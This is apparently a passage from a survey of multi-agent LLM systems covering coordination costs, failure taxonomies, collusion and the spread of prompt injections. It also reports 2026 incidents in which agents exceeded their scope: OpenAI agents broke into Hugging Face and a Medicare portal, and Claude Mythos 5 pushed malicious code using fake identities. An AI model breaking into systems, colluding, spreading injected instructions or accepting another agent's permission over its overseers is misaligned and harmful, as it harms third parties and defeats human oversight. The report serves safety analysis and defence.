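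The overlap is probably large, since repeated attempts at METR's tasks had the same result more often than independent attempts would.

Using different models or giving the agents different sources may help. A check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement is better still. For example, looking up the reservation in the airline's system catches a wrong date even if every agent has misread it.

Agents can also lose their independence when they communicate. In a case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised one another's forecasts dropped a correct minority view. It is therefore safer to record each agent's answer before it sees the others'.

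### What coordination costs

In Anthropic's data, a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. A single agent used about four times as many as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat. Some of that was waste, since early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions.

Context gets lost at every hand-over. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from it. Then

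*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. If the Berlin subagent reads that a fare is non-refundable and doesn't mention it, the orchestrator can't work that out from the message.

The inequality favours a single agent only if that agent makes full use of its context and has all the information that several agents would have. Either condition can fail, because models use long contexts imperfectly and three subagents can read more pages than would fit in one agent's context.

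Agents that share a workspace can also undo or contradict each other's work. Suppose two agents both read that €3,000 remains in the budget, and each buys tickets for €1,600. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it by €200. One agent should make all the purchases, or each should reserve its money before buying.

These problems grow faster than the team. If every agent talks to every other, *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, which is 6 for 4 agents and 45 for 10. Conflicting edits grow the same way, because any pair of agents can clash. If each agent changes 5 random files in a project of 500, any two have about a 5% chance of changing the same file, so 4 agents average 0.3 clashes and 10 average 2.2. If one of the 10 agents acts as an orchestrator, the team needs only 9 channels, but everything has to pass through the orchestrator's context window.

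### Comparing a team with one agent on the same budget

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents directed by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them by dividing the companies among the subagents, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

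But the team probably spent far more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The team's result is good evidence that several agents can make good use of a large token budget. Testing whether dividing the work itself helps requires giving a single agent the same budget.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared one agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, an orchestrator with subagents, debate, and a hybrid in which the subagents could also message each other. The tools, prompts and total reasoning budget were the same for all of them. In the revised version of the study, with 260 configurations, the best and worst teams compared with one agent as follows:

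| Task | Success of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

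The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%.

The records of the runs help explain the extremes. Financial analysis could be split among subagents, with one reading the news, another reading the company's filings and a third studying its operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall. For the same task, a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

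The token budget may have made teams look worse than they are. It averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, or 1,200 each for a team of four, and teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Coordination might take up a smaller share of a larger budget. The independent agents' answers were joined together without a vote, so their poor results aren't evidence against voting. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, too few to detect small differences.

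Tran and Kiela varied the budget. They gave four models questions that require chaining several facts together, and capped the total number of thinking tokens. These are the average scores:

| Arrangement | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Four agents with different roles | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent attempts and a judge | 33.3% | 42.0% |
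| Subtasks in parallel | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Pipeline | 37.9% | 38.7% |

With the larger budget, teams whose members all saw the whole question did nearly as well as the single agent, while teams that split the question still did worse. This fits the argument about lost context. The pipeline beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, but not when they only added irrelevant sentences. The agents had no tools, so the study can't show whether teams are better at gathering information.

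Both studies used small teams. Kim and colleagues also tried up to nine agents with two Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger one gained little beyond five with an orchestrator. In tests on software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, tokens per agent rose again and the total kept growing. The finding is about token use, not software quality, so it doesn't establish that eight is the best size. The tests also didn't hold the total token budget fixed, so they can't show whether one agent with the same number of tokens would have done as well.

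### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a widely used list of 14 kinds of failure. They drew it up from 150 runs of five multi-agent frameworks, then applied it to 1,642 runs of seven frameworks. A language model did the labelling and agreed with experts 94% of the time in a validation test.

| Group | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
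|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Between agents | 32.3% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
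| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Many of these failures don't come from working in a team, since a single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. The models were also from GPT-4o's generation.

A common failure isn't necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to successful runs as well as failed ones. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs and 59% of its successful ones. It checked its work wrongly in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. Wrong checks are therefore a much better warning sign than repeated steps, although hard tasks may cause both the wrong checks and the failures.

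The mix of failures also depends on the system. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, used MAST to classify more than 1,600 failed runs. The main failures were checking work incorrectly and ignoring another agent's input. Ignored input made up only 1.9% of failures in Cemri and colleagues' data. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents in the 2026 study received more advice they could ignore.

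### Tracing a failure to one agent

Suppose the Lisbon orchestrator leaves out the latest arrival time, the Berlin subagent picks the flight that lands after midnight, and the checker approves it. Two people then lose sleep, which any one of the three could have prevented by doing its job well.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If there are several decisive errors, it blames the earliest, which here is the orchestrator's brief. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but the earliest error isn't always the best one to fix. Improving the checker instead might catch this mistake and many others.

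Even with this definition, people found the failures hard to label. Three experts spent 84 hours between them labelling 184 failures from 127 systems, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of short logs (nine steps on average) and 35.7% of longer ones (29 steps on average). It named the right agent in 66.7% of the short logs and 82.1% of the longer ones. The percentages imply samples of only 63 short logs and 28 longer ones, so the estimates are imprecise. Real runs can also be far longer than 29 steps.

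Small models seem to contain more information about where a failure occurred than their answers show. When asked for the faulty step in short logs, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters was right at most 14.3% of the time, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was right 47.6% of the time. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled failures, but it could only have done so well if the activations contained useful information.

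### Which jobs suit several agents

Using several agents makes most sense when a job divides into parts that don't need each other's results, when there is too much to read for one context window, or when the user needs an answer quickly. The result also has to be worth the extra tokens. Suitable jobs include searching for flights from many cities and researching a long list of companies. Several agents are a poor choice when each step depends on the last or when all the agents need the same context. In 2025, Anthropic said most coding was a poor fit for these reasons.

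Using several agents probably helps less on a given task as models get stronger. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is rough, since debate between agents still helped a little on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and the statistical evidence for the pattern weakened after they corrected for testing many effects at once. Today's models are well ahead of the strongest ones they tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a single agent should now pass the threshold on more tasks. Context windows have also grown well beyond the 200,000 tokens that Anthropic designed its 2025 system around.

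Some reasons to use several agents don't depend on how capable the model is. Three searches run at once still finish sooner than three run in a row. Separate agents can also have separate permissions, so the agent that reads unfamiliar hotel pages never has access to the company card.

For six people from three cities, one agent is probably enough. If the company were bringing 600 people from 40 cities, it would make sense to have subagents search for tickets from each city and a single agent buy them, with a program checking each reservation against the list of names and the latest arrival time.

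## Failures that arise between agents

Even if the company uses a single agent for the Lisbon trip, that agent may have to deal with agents that belong to an airline, a hotel and other customers. The trip can fail even if every agent passed its developer's tests, because the right action for one agent often depends on what the others do. Testing an agent alone can miss this, just as a driving test on an empty road wouldn't show that keeping left is safe in Britain but dangerous in France.

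*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides failures between agents into three classes. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, at someone else's expense.

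### Miscoordination

Suppose the airline cancels Ana's flight, and either the agent that bought her ticket or the airline's agent could replace it. If both agents make the same assumption about who should replace it, she gets one new ticket. If each thinks the job is its own, she gets two, and if each leaves it to the other, she gets none.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones. American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the Indian convention in the test was to pull to the left. Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

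Newer models also have trouble coordinating when they share no conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested agents that had no chance to agree on anything beforehand. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, but she and Bob have never agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair 5 points overall.

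If Bob reads the light correctly with probability *q*, and always guesses, the signal is worth

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

This exceeds 5 only if *q* is above 75%. For strangers, *q* is about 50% and the signal is worth nothing, so Alice should remove the wall. Instead, Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" naturally meant a cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it meant a dog. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. Greater capability doesn't reliably solve the problem, since some much smaller models chose the safe option and GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Agents consistently chose the safe option when they were all given the same written principles for coordination.

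The agents in that game couldn't communicate, but letting agents communicate doesn't always help. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Messages reduced clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or arrived too late, and agents also broke promises or misjudged what their partners were doing. The researchers chose features that overlap, so the results probably overstate the problem for work that divides cleanly.

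### Conflict

An agent can also cause trouble by serving its user well. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose 20 groups want dinner in an area with 60 tables, and each group's agent tries to reserve five. The first 12 agents take every table, although their groups need only 12, and the other eight groups get nothing. Making each agent more loyal to its user wouldn't help, but requiring a deposit for each table might.

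In GovSim, a benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents shared a lake for fishing, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if together they took too much. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. These were models from 2024 in simple simulations, so the figure is weak evidence of how current agents would behave. The result still illustrates why testing an agent alone isn't enough, because a lone agent has no others to compete with for the resource.

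### Collusion

Suppose two hotels near the meeting let agents set their prices. If both charge a high price, each earns €100 a night. If one undercuts the other, it earns €150 that night, but its rival then cuts its price too, and both earn €60 a night from then on. Undercutting gains €50 once and loses €40 on every later night, so an agent that expects this response has a reason to keep its price high. The agents can collude this way without exchanging messages or being told to.

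Evidence of this comes from real markets, though the software involved was simpler than today's agents. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in areas with two competitors, according to Hammond and colleagues. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that margins rose when both competitors had adopted the software but not when only one had. This suggests the increase came from how the programs responded to each other.

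The evidence on language models comes from simulated markets with only a few sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar language-model agents readily kept prices high. Pairing a language-model agent with a simpler program that learned by trial and error prevented this, because the program couldn't interpret the agent's prices as an offer to cooperate. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model firms, given memory, divided markets among themselves without communicating.

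Reading agents' reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard against collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose stated reasons best matched what drove its prices still set them above the competitive level. A monitor that looks only for dishonest explanations could therefore miss collusion.

Much less is known about whether agents favour or protect one another. Hammond and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI systems may choose to deal with other AI systems over people, partly because of bias but also because other AI systems are faster, cheaper or more compatible. An agent with this bias might be too lenient when checking another agent's work. But agents may also help each other because it is useful, so cooperation alone is weak evidence of loyalty.

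### How errors and instructions spread

Suppose one agent writes that the Lisbon hotel "probably includes breakfast". The next agent shortens this to "breakfast included", so a third leaves breakfast out of the budget. The third agent has treated a guess as fact, although no agent checked it.

Hammond and colleagues measured how facts degrade by having GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles eight times in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the original articles, but fewer than 60% after eight rewrites. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining facts. A current model told to preserve facts would probably do much better.

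Whether a false claim or hostile instruction spreads widely depends on *R*, the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes it. If eight agents start with it, the numbers of newly affected agents are:

| Round | *R* = 0.5 | *R* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 1 | 64 |
| Total | 15 | 120 |

If an agent carrying an instruction meets *n* others and passes it on with probability *p* at each meeting, it spreads the instruction to an average of *R* = *np* agents. The spread dies out if *R* is below 1 and grows if *R* is above 1, until too few unaffected agents remain to sustain it. Growth therefore requires each agent to have more than 1/*p* meetings.

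*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with messages optimised to make agents pass them on. Agents that had stored a message in the file that sets their instructions for every session passed it on successfully 55% of the time. At that rate, the number of agents carrying the message grows if each carrier meets at least two others. Agents that had stored it in another file succeeded 17% of the time, so each would need to meet at least six others. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions should therefore slow the spread considerably.

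A short warning about ideas that spread themselves worked even better, making agents almost immune. Warned agents sometimes persuaded affected ones to delete the message. Agents with a task also spread the message less, mostly because they got distracted. Resistance varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Instructions can also spread between agents that never communicate directly. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulated users exchanged documents and asked their assistants to read or write them. Some documents contained a prompt injection that assistants could save to memory and copy into later documents. In groups of 30 assistants that started with three such documents, the injection reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running two weaker models. Each assistant affected early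 passed it to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this average fell below 1 as the group ran out of unaffected assistants.

The conditions favoured the attacker. All the assistants in a group used the same model, nothing screened what they saved, and they could send files to a service that the attacker controlled. Finding an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took about 4,000 trial jobs. The study also points to several defences. In a test, a filter on new memories caught every hostile one but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. A harness could block unapproved outside services or ask the user before sending files to them. Screening the most widely shared documents would help, because 20% of the affected assistants caused 69% of the spread. Clearing an assistant's memory isn't enough, because the assistant may read an infected document again.

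Agents have also influenced one another in a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during security tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately had found a way to communicate and adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped because it doubted it had permission, then continued when another told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part.

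### What Moltbook shows

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, lets researchers study agents run by different people. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As on human forums, activity was very uneven and attention to posts faded over time. These patterns don't show whether agents or people decided what to post.

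Some of Moltbook's strangest content, such as a religion about lobsters, is not clear evidence that agents were developing a culture of their own. A post about the religion might be an agent's own invention, its owner's idea or a person's joke. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that early reports implied little or no checking of whether an account belonged to an agent or a person, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people got around the checks to run spam and prompt injection campaigns. Even a genuine agent follows a file in which its owner can specify its beliefs, personality and posting habits.

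*Form Without Function* (2026) separates some of these influences by looking at what happened when the platform's instructions changed. Posting volume, spam and voting also changed, so the instructions probably drove them. The agents' flattering tone and similar vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests they come from the underlying models. Agents hardly ever argued, and votes carried little information. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) likewise cites evidence that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its configuration file and much less on social feedback.

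People tried to spread hostile instructions on Moltbook. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with prompt injections within 72 hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages there, but none were very successful. Their own messages also failed on a simulated version of the site, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. These failures are only mildly reassuring about the Lisbon agent, which would have more reason to trust a colleague's document than a stranger's post.

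### Who answers for a failed trip

Suppose the airline moves Ana from a flight on the evening of the 13th to one the next morning. The hotel gives away her room because she doesn't arrive, and she misses the start of the meeting. Four agents from three companies took part:

| Agent | Run by | What it did | What it could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | Ana's company | Accepted the new flight | That she would miss a night at the hotel and the start of the meeting |
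| Checking agent | Ana's company | Counted six tickets and six rooms | That the new arrival time didn't fit |
| Airline's agent | The airline | Found her the next available seat | Only that she would arrive a day late |
| Hotel's agent | The hotel | Applied its no-show rule | That nobody had asked whether she was still coming |

Only the company's agents had enough information to see the whole problem. The airline and the hotel can each say that their agent followed the rules, so the company may well have to bear the loss. That seems fair for the missed meeting, which the airline's agent knew nothing about, but less clearly so for the room, since one message to the guest could have saved the booking.

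The law doesn't yet settle such cases well. Hammond and colleagues describe the rules on agents' contractual obligations and accountability for harm as underdeveloped. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that it is unclear who is liable for what pricing agents do when no person intended to collude. Finding the cause of a failure is also hard, and Qi and colleagues warn that tracing it by hand becomes impractical as runs get longer and agents depend more on each other.

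Even within one company, a warning may not reach the people who need it. One team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. Companies whose agents work together should therefore agree in advance who has to pass on changes, who can stop the work and who is responsible for the whole result. For the Lisbon trip, the company's travel manager could take that responsibility and receive every change to a flight or room.

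### When several agents are safer than one

Several agents can also prevent failures that one agent would cause alone. If the booking agent makes a mistake on 5% of trips and a checker catches 80% of those mistakes, 1% of trips go wrong. But if half of the mistakes come from a misreading that both agents share, the checker catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so 3% of trips go wrong.

A checker therefore needs different information or a different model from the agent it checks. It also needs the power to stop a purchase, and it shouldn't take orders from that agent. The agent in the Hugging Face incident had the right doubts but accepted another agent's permission. If only the user or the harness can give permission, a persuasive message from another agent isn't enough to authorize an action.

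Separate roles limit the damage if the harness enforces those roles. But an agent without a payment card can still mislead the agent that has one, so the purchasing agent should check the price and dates directly with the hotel. Limiting which agents can contact each other also helps. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests with a team of six coding agents, ideas rarely spread when the first affected agent could message only one other agent.

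Using different models makes shared mistakes and collusion less likely, but it can make miscoordination worse, as the game with the light showed. The Lisbon team could use different models for booking and checking while giving both the same written rules, including which agent replaces a cancelled flight.

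## How better capabilities change the risk of a deployed agent

As agents improve, the chance of a mistake on each task can fall while the total harm rises, because people give them more and larger jobs and check less of the work.

### A simple model of expected harm

Expected harm is

*H* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the chance that a task leads to a harmful action, *u* is the chance that nobody and nothing stops the action in time, and *s* is the average cost of an action that goes through.

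Suppose a travel company's agent buys a ticket for the wrong week on one trip in 1,000. Staff check every booking and catch 80% of these mistakes while they can still cancel. A better model makes the mistake on one trip in 10,000, so the company gives it 100 times as many trips. Staff now check few bookings and catch 20% of the mistakes.

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 100,000 |
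| Chance of a harmful action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful actions | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody stops one | 20% | 80% |
| Cost of each | €500 | €500 |
| Expected harm | €100 | €4,000 |
| Expected harm per task | 10 cents | 4 cents |

Each trip is safer, but the total loss is 40 times as high. To keep the total at €100, the better model would have to make the mistake on only one trip in 400,000. The company may well accept the higher loss, since the agent also does 100 times as much work. But it's a worse deal for people who don't benefit, such as a stranger whose server the agent breaks into.

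The model works for only one kind of harm at a time. Suppose 99% of harmful actions cost €100 each and staff stop 90% of them, while the other 1% cost €100,000 each and staff stop none. The average harmful action then costs €1,099 and has a 10.9% chance of going through. Multiplying those averages gives an expected harm of about €120 per harmful action, but the true figure is about €1,010, more than eight times as much, because the costliest actions are also the hardest to stop. That could easily be true of agents, since the skill needed to do serious damage may also help an agent get past a check.

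Anthropic described this combination in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release so far, but also more capable, more autonomous in use and better at working around restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic also considered it the model with the greatest alignment-related risk. A model can be better aligned and still pose more risk if *p* falls while the other three terms rise.

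### How capabilities combine

Some risks appear only when several capabilities improve together. Memory and protocols, for example, multiply each other's effect. If an agent saves a prompt injection to memory and uses it in 50 later bookings, one successful attack can spoil up to 50 trips. If 20 agents connected by a protocol accept the same false information and each makes 50 bookings, the attack can spoil up to 1,000.

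Planning makes permissions harder to review. Suppose the Lisbon agent may correct entries in the company's list of approved hotels, and may book any approved hotel without asking. Each permission seems harmless, but an agent that plans ahead can add a hotel to the list and then book it. Reviewing ten permissions one by one takes ten checks, but there are 90 possible sequences of two different permissions and 720 of three. Most of these sequences are harmless, but no one will check them all, and a better planner is more likely to find the harmful ones.

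In July 2026, agents combined these abilities in two security tests without an attacker prompting them. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. In OpenAI's test, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials online and posted them where agents in later runs could pick them up. The agents had, in effect, built a shared memory that their testers hadn't given them. Anyone who assumed that every run started fresh would have underestimated the risk in both cases.

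### Accidents, misuse and goals nobody gave

An improvement's effect on risk also depends on where the harm comes from. In an accident, the agent tries to do what the user wants and gets it wrong. In misuse, someone who owns the agent or has hijacked it wants the harm. An agent can also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, usually as a step towards one it was given.

| Kind of harm | Example | What reduces it | What increases it |
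|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Booking the wrong week | Better task understanding and checking of results | Longer runs and larger jobs, with fewer checks by people |
| Misuse | Buying tickets with stolen cards | Refusing harmful requests and resisting prompt injection | Planning, tool use and teamwork, which make fraud cheaper |
| A goal nobody gave | Breaking into an airline's system to get a lower fare | Training that rewards staying within scope | Planning, tool use and persistence, which open more ways around a limit |

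Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compare the last kind to a genie that grants a wish literally. They note that a filter for bad instructions can't help when the instructions were fine. They also complain that no benchmark scores whether a system does what the user meant. This slightly overstates the gap, because tests such as OverEager-Bench cover part of the problem, though only part.

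Better task understanding should prevent many accidents, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that it may do little about goals nobody gave.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI used an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

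OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister also said no personal information was believed to be affected. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

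The known damage was small, but OpenAI took almost two months to find the breach and another month to report it. It sent the report to a public inbox for security tips, where staff noticed it the next day. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this wasn't a failure of a product in use. But the agent was doing ordinary research, and nobody had asked it to test anyone's security.

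OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. With that many runs, even a one-in-a-billion event should happen a few times. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face break-in began during tests of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, internal-only model could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left out the safeguards it uses in its products. The models weren't supposed to have internet access, but they gained it through a previously unknown flaw in other software. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving it.

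By 13 July, the agents had run code on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after its agents reached the internet.

OpenAI's technical report lists earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents in this kind of test. On-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. In the model's terms, *u* was high partly because people saw the warning signs and let the run continue.

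OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the behaviour. This is plausible, since the agents made little effort to look like ordinary users, but those safeguards were absent in this case, so the claim rests on the company's own judgement.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's test, later in July, was also meant to measure hacking ability. It gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

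In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, so the agent hadn't broken out of its test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault.

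During the test, Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether that belief explained the attack. They took a summary of the original run from just before the model submitted the code, and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

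With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to a summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An agent might take the user's own instructions more seriously than a summary. Still, a mistaken belief is not the whole explanation, because the model could state the facts correctly and attack anyway.

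Its reasoning was also often poor. It concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that reasoning like this could also mislead a monitor that reads it, which would raise *u* as well as *p*.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, a newer model called Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better. Their training may have been better, or they may have realised that they were in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of testing explains part of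 the improvement, because Opus 5.5 more often suspected in its reasoning that someone was evaluating its alignment. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it believes the situation is real.

### What tests can say about deployment

Anthropic found four more intrusions in its own records. In each, a Claude model taking an outside company's security test had accidentally been given internet access after being told it had none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as severe.

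Most of the agents in those runs probably had neither the opportunity nor a reason to break into a system, so we can't conclude that Claude does so once in 120 million runs. An earlier search covered about 141,000 security test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three intrusions, or one in 47,000 runs. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The models, the tasks and the definition of misbehaviour all differed, so *p* isn't a property of a model that stays fixed from one setting to another.

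None of these intrusions happened in an ordinary product. Most came from tests of hacking ability with safeguards off, so they aren't a sound basis for estimating how often a travel-booking agent will attack an airline. But the intrusions still affected real people at Hugging Face and the Australian government. Agents also overreach in ordinary use, as when they deleted databases at SaaStr and PocketOS, though those agents didn't exploit unknown flaws to get out of a sandbox.

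### Can quotas and permissions keep agents under control?

People disagree about whether such incidents could lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, from May 2026, reports that many Chinese experts think the danger is overstated. They argue that the alarming scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down.

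Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, takes nearly the opposite view. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

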